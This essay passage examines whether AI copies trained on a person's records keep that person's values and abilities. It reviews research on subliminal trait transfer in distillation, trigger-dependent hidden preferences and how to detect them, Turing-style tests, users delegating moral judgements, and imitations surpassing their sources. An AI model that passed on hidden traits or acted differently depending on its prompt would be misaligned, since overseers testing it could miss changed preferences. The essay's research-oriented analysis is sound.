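*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting point, because only closely matched networks turn the same preference into the same odd pattern of numbers. That claim now looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures.

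With number lists, however, transfer between different models was weak. When teacher and student were the same small model from the Pythia family, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Their median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of only 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also report weaker transfer between different models. The gap largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's full probabilities for every next word instead of a sample of its output.

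This limits how far the findings on subliminal learning apply to copies of humans. The administrator's brain and the copy's network share no starting parameters, so the mathematical argument gives no reason to expect her unspoken preferences to reach the copy through her spreadsheets. She also supplies choices rather than probabilities, which is closer to the setting where transfer between different models was weak. Every teacher in these experiments was a language model, which is far more like the student than any person is.

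If the hospital trains a second generation of copies on the first generation's work, however, and builds both from the same base model, it meets the conditions for strong transfer. A first copy that undervalues silent patients might pass on that fault through laundry schedules or parking rotas that never mention a patient. This extrapolates from results about animals and politicians to something subtler, but the hospital would be unlikely to notice the fault by reading the rotas.

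Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the rest fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the parameters, though in a much smaller model.

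Nief and colleagues also trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction at the start of every example. One version of the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in only 12.9% without it, not far above the 8.9% for a model that had received no such training. A hospital that tested its copy with one opening instruction and used it with another could therefore miss a changed preference.

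In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have the teacher generate data for several different tasks and examine how each dataset changes a student's parameters. The teacher's trait pushes the parameters in a consistent direction across the datasets. Developers can strengthen that direction until the trait becomes obvious, or remove it. The method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill at the task. It assumes that the teacher and student share a base model. A hospital could arrange this for later generations of copies, but not for the first, whose teacher is the administrator herself.

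## Whether people notice the difference, and whom they trust

Most people who use a learned imitation will judge it as they would a stranger, by talking to it, rather than by running a trade-off test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at UC San Diego, measured how well people can tell a machine from a human by talking to it, using the setup Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time.

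That result depended on a persona prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, it won only 36% of the time. Llama 3.1 won 56% of the time with the same persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s with scripted replies, won 23%. According to Jones, models with the right prompts can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people.

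An exact imitation would have won half the time, because judges could only have guessed. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, which means the judges were responding to a real difference but misreading it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), each judge talked to a single partner. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, and real people passed in only 66%. Judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). Those who knew more about language models, or had played more games, tended to be better at spotting the machine.

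A short, casual chat reveals style and warmth, but it doesn't require anyone to divide something scarce. The persona in the 2025 test was invented, so there was no real person whose priorities the model could have got wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that passing such a test rules out only the differences a judge can detect. A few lines of instructions about manner doubled GPT-4.5's score, so a hospital could make its copy of the administrator much more convincing without making the copy's priorities any closer to hers.

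### A Turing test for moral judgements

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave judges material more closely related to values. They used 60 scenarios from earlier moral psychology research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the "impersonal" dilemmas the harm was indirect, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas the participant would have to cause the harm directly, such as by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

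Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written reason. The researchers also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two OpenAI models, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003. They showed 153 new participants about 45 answers each, roughly half of them from a model. For every answer, participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the reason. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

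Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time when the machine answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003. The newer model was easier to spot, perhaps because it was more pedantic and often repeated the wording of the question.

Much of this success depended on style. The researchers had a model rewrite davinci-002's reasons in under 120 characters, keeping the meaning but adding occasional spelling mistakes. Another 77 participants found the rewritten reasons harder to identify, and in personal dilemmas their accuracy fell below 60%, though it was still better than chance. They still treated typos as a sign of a human author, even though the rewritten reasons contained about as many as the human ones.

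Words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", also made participants suspect a machine. The model did use such words more in the rewritten answers, so they were a fair clue to authorship there. They were a poor guide to values, because neither model was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and davinci-003 was less willing in personal dilemmas.

The next table shows which answers participants agreed with more, combining the results for both models before any rewriting.

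| Scenario | By the true author | By the author participants guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | People's answers | Answers they thought were human |
| Impersonal dilemma | No significant difference | Answers they thought were human |
| Personal dilemma | The models' answers | Answers they thought were human |

In personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with the machine-written answers but tended to think that people had written the answers they liked. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But nobody told participants who had written each answer, so they may also have assumed that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. An experiment that randomly labeled answers "human" or "AI" could separate the two explanations.

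The preference for the models' answers in personal dilemmas was significant only for davinci-003, and it needn't mean that the model reasoned better. Suppose 80% of people would refuse to push the man off the bridge, and a model always refuses. A randomly chosen participant will agree with the model 80% of the time, but with another randomly chosen person only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The model gets more agreement because it never gives the minority's answer. Garcia and colleagues similarly suggest that newer models may learn to give socially accepted answers, so their answers vary less. A copy that replaced the administrator's unusual priorities with common ones could therefore be more popular with her colleagues than she is.

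Both models belong to the GPT-3.5 family and are now very old. The researchers collected their data between February and May 2024, did not preregister the study, and call the results a snapshot of that generation. They expect the link between belief and agreement to persist in newer models because it seems to depend on how people divide the world into "us" and "them". But they say this also needs testing.

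Garcia and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, by Aharoni and colleagues and by Dillion and colleagues, participants rated language models' moral answers above human ones on dimensions such as intelligence and morality. Such ratings matter to somebody choosing an adviser, but they are very weak evidence of whether an imitation is faithful.

### From sounding human to sharing values

People who trust an imitation because it sounds human are relying on an inference that usually works with other people. Until recently, anything that could hold a conversation had a body that could be hurt, had been raised by people, and needed the goodwill of others. Those experiences shape how people talk and much of what they care about, so hearing someone talk was good evidence that they shared at least the most common human values.

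Even among people, how someone sounds is only a rough guide to what they value. Two nurses can sound equally kind and disagree about which ward should get help first. It is a worse guide when someone has a reason to seem trustworthy, as con artists do. Similarly, an employer learns less from interviewing a candidate who has rehearsed the answers.

An imitation is a more extreme case because its training selects directly for likeness. Suppose half of the copies a hospital might train keep the administrator's priorities and the rest distort them. If 98% of the faithful copies and 97% of the distorted ones sound like her, then learning that a copy sounds like her raises the probability that it is faithful from 50% to only 50.3%. Better training would make more copies sound like her, but that wouldn't help unless it also made distorted copies rarer.

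These figures would be too pessimistic for large differences in values because, as Cohen and Hutter argued, training is likely to correct obvious departures from human behaviour. An imitation's resemblance to humans is therefore some evidence against a large distortion in its values, but almost no evidence against a slight one.

People are also quick to see values where there may be none. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, note that people tend to read intention or even morality into simple automated actions when they can't see how a machine works. Language makes this easier. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted ChatGPT's human-like behaviours into 17 kinds. Under moral reasoning, they include a reply in which ChatGPT claims to be "committed to providing accurate,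 unbiased, and appropriate information". A model can learn to produce that sentence from text, whether or not its later choices fit it.

Babel and colleagues recommend that most human-like systems openly remind users that they are machines. This would be more honest, but it might not help users judge when to trust the systems. Their paper cites Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs about a chatbot can lead users to apply the wrong social norms to it, even when they know what it is. And if the moral Turing test did find a bias against AI, a reminder could make people agree less with good and bad answers alike. The hospital's staff need to know which of the copy's decisions to doubt, and they can't learn that from a label saying "machine".

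### When users hand over their value judgements

Many people ask assistants for moral verdicts and accept them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "value judgment distortion potential". This arises when a user delegates moral judgements to the assistant, so that its values could replace the user's own. Despite the similar name, it is a risk to the user's values, not an error in imitating anyone.

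Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong, such as whether the user is a good person | 1 in 210 |
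| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement, and may trust only the AI's guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

Language models coded users' conversations so that the researchers could work without reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Over 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of the human rating on a set that people had also labelled. This standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a rater that called every conversation mild would fail it only on the severe ones. The first filter also removed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind. Sharma and colleagues therefore offer the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

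The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or delegated actions, although Anthropic's chart shows a figure closer to 9.5%. For software development it was below 1%. When users left value judgements to Claude, it most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users almost always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them.

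The researchers detected no case in the main sample where a user had actually adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But their method could detect such a case only if the user came to regret the judgement and said so in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone whose priorities had shifted without their noticing.

Users' ratings didn't reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement, but those signs often included regret, so some of the drop came from how these conversations were identified.

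The study doesn't measure how faithfully Claude imitates anyone. Using a perfect copy of a wise friend could count as severe if someone let it settle every moral question, and a badly distorted copy would cause no concern if nobody asked it about values. The study still gives reason not to rely on users to catch mistakes. If a night manager asks the administrator's copy whether she is wrong to leave the dementia ward short-staffed, and she responds as Claude's users did, she probably won't argue, and her satisfaction with the answer wouldn't show that the administrator would have given it.

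### What would justify trust

Sharma and colleagues call for standard tests of which values each model expresses, how stable those values are across settings, and how well they suit different groups of users. People could then choose an assistant with some idea of its values. A hospital that wants a copy of one administrator needs a narrower test that compares the copy's choices with hers in the work the copy will do.

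A narrow job makes that comparison manageable. Moving one nurse among four named wards for a day involves far fewer considerations than planning the hospital's budget, and most mistakes can be corrected the next morning. The hospital can test the close trade-offs that arise in this job, as described earlier, and give the copy no authority outside it. A fixed rule, such as calling the administrator whenever more beds are full than on any day in her files, would be safer than relying on the copy to recognize when a situation is beyond its ability.

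Even a perfect result on ordinary decisions justifies less confidence than people might expect. Suppose the administrator and her copy agree on all of 300 randomly chosen mornings. If they disagreed on 1% of mornings overall, the chance of this result would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't comfortably rule out three or four wrong decisions a year, all of which might hurt the same ward.

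Once the copy is in use, the hospital should record each disagreement between the copy and the administrator. On some mornings she should choose a ward before she sees the copy's choice, because she may be as reluctant to overrule it as anyone else. The record should include which ward each of them chose and how much each ward needed the nurse, so that any bias against particular patients is visible.

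Which mornings the administrator checks matters a great deal. The copy that wrongly passes over the dementia ward does so on about 18 mornings a year. If she checks one morning in ten at random, she will find about two of these errors, too few to show a pattern. If all 18 fall among the 60 mornings when the wards' needs are closest, checking those 60 will find every one. A few random checks are still worthwhile, in case the copy also makes mistakes where nobody expects them. The hospital should have nurses, not the copy, estimate the wards' needs, because a copy that underestimates the dementia ward's needs could leave the mornings it gets wrong off the list.

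## Does an imitation of a human have human-level ability?

A system trained to copy a person may turn out more able than that person, less able, or better at some kinds of work and worse at others. If the hospital plans to supervise the copy of the administrator as it would supervise her, it is assuming that the two can do roughly the same things, which the training does not guarantee.

### Why imitating a master is harder than beating one

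In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, a program could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, just by finding better moves, but to imitate him well enough to fool a scholar of his games, it would also have to know which good moves he would overlook. Yudkowsky added that people are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it copies on top of its own. He concluded that an AI able to pass for human under the strictest questioning would probably be more intelligent than anyone alive. Christiano agreed and said this was why nobody could rely on perfect imitation.

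The argument is about the system that learns to imitate, not the finished copy. An exact copy of the administrator would be as good at her job as she is. But a system that could work out from her files what she would do in every situation would have an ability she lacks, since she couldn't do the same for a colleague. Yudkowsky saw a practical problem in this, because developers would have a dangerously capable system before they had a copy they could trust.

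The history of computer chess fits his view. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and the best programs now play far better than any human, but predicting what people will play is still difficult. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a model whose first guess matches the move a person made 57.1% of the time, up from the previous record of 55.9%. Even an exact imitation would score below 100%, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. If a player chooses each of two moves half the time, the imitation will guess right only half the time.

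Yudkowsky extended the argument to language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model predicting the text after the equals sign has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them and infeasible when the primes are large enough. Similarly, a model has to predict as it goes along a verse that its author may have spent hours writing. Next-word training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. Some commenters disputed this reasoning. One pointed out that greater than human intelligence would also help with the task of being a human, and another that we can't infer what a particular system will achieve from what its training rewards. By 2024, one of these commenters considered the question academic because developers were no longer training models on human text alone.

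### How a copy of many people can beat each of them

Most imitations learn from many people at once, and this can be enough to make them better than any of their sources. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

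If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such advisers, the figure rises to 92%. If the three had all learned from the same faulty textbook and made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

An imitation trained on all three advisers learns how often they give each answer. If it picks answers at random in those proportions, it is right 70% of the time, no better than one adviser chosen at random. If it always gives the most common answer, it is right 78.4% of the time. Developers control how a model picks answers with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model chooses answers with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer.

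*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, an early imitation of human chess players. Maia is a family of networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1199, on the free chess site Lichess. The networks choose moves without looking ahead. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* states that every Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. It compares playing against Maia 1100 to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

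Ratings suggest that the weakest Maia plays better than the people it imitates, but that the strongest does not. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100 a rating of 1487 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Its Lichess rating was 1446 in 2024, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600. Even at 1446, it should score about 85% against a player rated 1150. But Maia 1900's Lichess rating was 1686 in April 2026, at which it should score only about 18% against a player rated 1950.

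Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the committee explanation directly in *Transcendence*. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, using only the written moves. With the temperature near 0, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but they didn't do so at a temperature of 1. The researchers also proved that a model at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its sources if every source faces the same situations and contributes equally. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions.

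The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because better players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer separate mistakes to average out. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, but could measure it only in positions that occur in many games, mostly near the beginning or end. They also caution that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

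An imitation can outperform its sources by giving their most common answer, as well as by averaging them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on invented facts written up by simulated experts. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had only a fifth of the facts right, but the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts' wrong answers were scattered across many alternatives, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

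Real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers, for example, will then have written most of the text about law. It may also combine facts that appear only in separate sources. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country the town belongs to, the model may be able to name her country of birth. Such effects may explain why the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study showed more knowledge than the people they imitated.

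### When the thinking leaves no trace

A record of somebody's decisions leaves out most of the thinking behind them. A strong chess player may examine dozens of continuations before choosing a move, but the game record shows only the move. A network like Maia has to arrive at that move in a single step.

This would explain why Maia 1900 is weaker than its sources. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had already noticed that each successive Maia improves by much less than the players it learned from. They report a similar shortfall in Go, where programs trained to imitate masters had reached only the middle of the expert range. Looking ahead a little made Maia stronger and better at predicting people's moves. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those around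 1100. Stronger players probably plan more deeply, so a model that can't plan loses more accuracy when predicting them.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement. The researchers trained a program, Allie, on 91 million human games and the players' ratings, so users can choose the level at which it plays. They put several versions on Lichess and estimated each version's strength from its games against people.

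| How Allie chose its moves | Level against opponents rated about 1100 | Level against opponents rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the learned probabilities | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most probable move for a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Equal search on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

All the versions except the second row adjusted to their opponent's rating. Imitation alone nearly matched the weak players but fell about 360 points short of the strong ones. Always playing the most probable move, which works like a majority vote, closed only about a third of that gap. Allie closed the rest by searching ahead, especially in positions where a person would have stopped to think. Everything Allie had learned still came from human games, so the shortfall was mainly due to the lack of search.

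In the same study, Maia 1100 performed at a rating of only 1251 against opponents rated about 1100, so averaging may have helped it less than its Lichess rating suggests.

The administrator's files have the same kind of gap. They record that she sent the nurse to the dementia ward on a certain morning, but perhaps not that she had walked through at seven and seen the breakfasts untouched. Her copy can't learn to notice untouched breakfasts from records that don't mention them, so it would be a worse manager than she is. Its mistakes would fall mainly on patients whose needs nobody had written down. The hospital could reduce the gap by asking her to record her reasons, though she may not be aware of all of them.

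A person also keeps learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment, whereas children learn from birth by watching, acting and asking. They also say that systems that learn only by observation struggle to tell causes from correlations. They are promoting a different design, so they have an interest in stressing the gap. Models can use new information within a conversation, but that doesn't change their parameters.

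A good enough imitation might learn as a person does, if its training covered how people improve over months and years. Sceptics answer with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself chess by playing against itself. In it, developers train another model on the full record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, then ask it to continue to a far superhuman level without playing any games or changing its parameters. The sceptics are confident that the model would fail, and they think an imitation of a scientist would likewise fail to make the discoveries the scientist would make over the next ten years. Defenders of imitation expect that better methods could copy the learning process itself. Nobody has built such methods yet, so present evidence can't settle the disagreement.

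### When training rewards results instead of resemblance

With reinforcement learning, a program's ability no longer depends on human ability. A chess program rewarded for winning can keep improving past the level of the best human player. If nobody had ever played Go, a program would have no games to imitate, but it could still master Go by playing against itself.

How well a network design plays chess depends on what its training rewards. Monroe and colleagues trained one design on people's moves to make Maia-3. They also trained it on games that the chess program Leela played against itself, and this version added over 100 rating points to Leela, which then won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual computer chess champion.

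Today's AI assistants start as imitations, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks that are easy to score. This training can change their values as well as their ability. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man from people who always spare the ghosts, and its developers then reward it for points. It will soon play better than those people and stop sparing the ghosts, because eating them scores points.

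There is no reason to expect imitation training to bring every ability to the same level, and comparisons with people show uneven results. The strongest chess programs play better than any human. When Rmus and colleagues gave people and AI agents the same short psychological tasks, the agents' results were statistically similar to people's on fewer than half of them. Deployed models can't keep learning, as Dupoux and colleagues describe, so they lag behind toddlers in one important respect. These comparisons use different systems and very different measures, so they can't be averaged into a single level of ability.

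Unevenness can also appear without reinforcement learning. Centaur, for example, scored about as well as people on slot machines but did much worse at sorting cards.

### What averaging does to minority values

When an imitation averages out mistakes, it may also remove minority values. Suppose seven of ten administrators would send a nurse to the busiest ward, and the other three would send her to the ward where patients can't complain, because they care more about those patients. A model trained on all ten and set to a temperature near 0 will always choose the busiest ward, dropping the minority's choice just as it would drop a mistake.

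In chess, the result of the game shows which moves were mistakes. The hospital has no such score. A test of agreement would favour a model that ignores the minority, just as participants in a moral Turing test would agree most with a model that never gave the minority's answer. It is tempting to build such a model, since Peng and colleagues also got their best digital twins by having GPT-4.1 give its most probable answer.

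It is plausible but not established that averaging removes minority values in practice. The arithmetic shows that it can happen, but the chess experiments tested moves, not values. Peng and colleagues' twins gave less varied answers than people, as we would expect if averaging had erased unusual views. But a model that knows too little about each person would also give answers that are too similar.

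The risk is different for a copy of one person. In the closest trade-off described earlier, the administrator chooses the silent ward 73% of the time. A copy with the same weights and a temperature near 0 would choose it every time. If her choices vary only because she is inconsistent, the copy has kept her priorities and removed the inconsistency. But she may choose the vocal ward the other 27% of the time because a child is there, and the files don't mention children. The copy would then have lost something she cares about, and the hospital couldn't tell from her files which explanation was right.

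### What a claim of human-level ability needs

Training a system on human examples sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its ability, so the common claim that an imitation can be only as capable as a person, and that people can therefore supervise it, needs separate evidence. Even Christiano's amplification, which starts with weak agents, requires developers to know how weak those agents are. This problem affects Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety less, because their argument relies on how people behave rather than how capable they are, but it applies only to systems that really do imitate people.

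Testers can easily underestimate an imitation. Someone who saw Allie play only against beginners would have rated it around 1130. The same network plays about 1,000 rating points better against a strong opponent, and almost 400 points better again with some search. A language model asked to write as an average employee may likewise perform worse than it could as an expert. To measure an imitation's ability, the hospital has to try to get its best performance, by asking for an expert's answer, lowering the temperature, giving it time to reason and letting several copies of it work together.

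The hospital also has to test each ability separately. The administrator's copy might write more persuasive memos than she does but be worse at noticing that a ward is in trouble. Its average score could match hers, even though the combination is more dangerous than either difference alone, because the copy would be good at defending decisions it had made badly.

These test results also stop applying once the copy is trained further. If it can't learn on the job, the hospital will want to add a way to learn, perhaps by rewarding it for shorter waiting times. It would then no longer be purely an imitation, so neither its old test scores nor its original resemblance to her would show that it was still safe.
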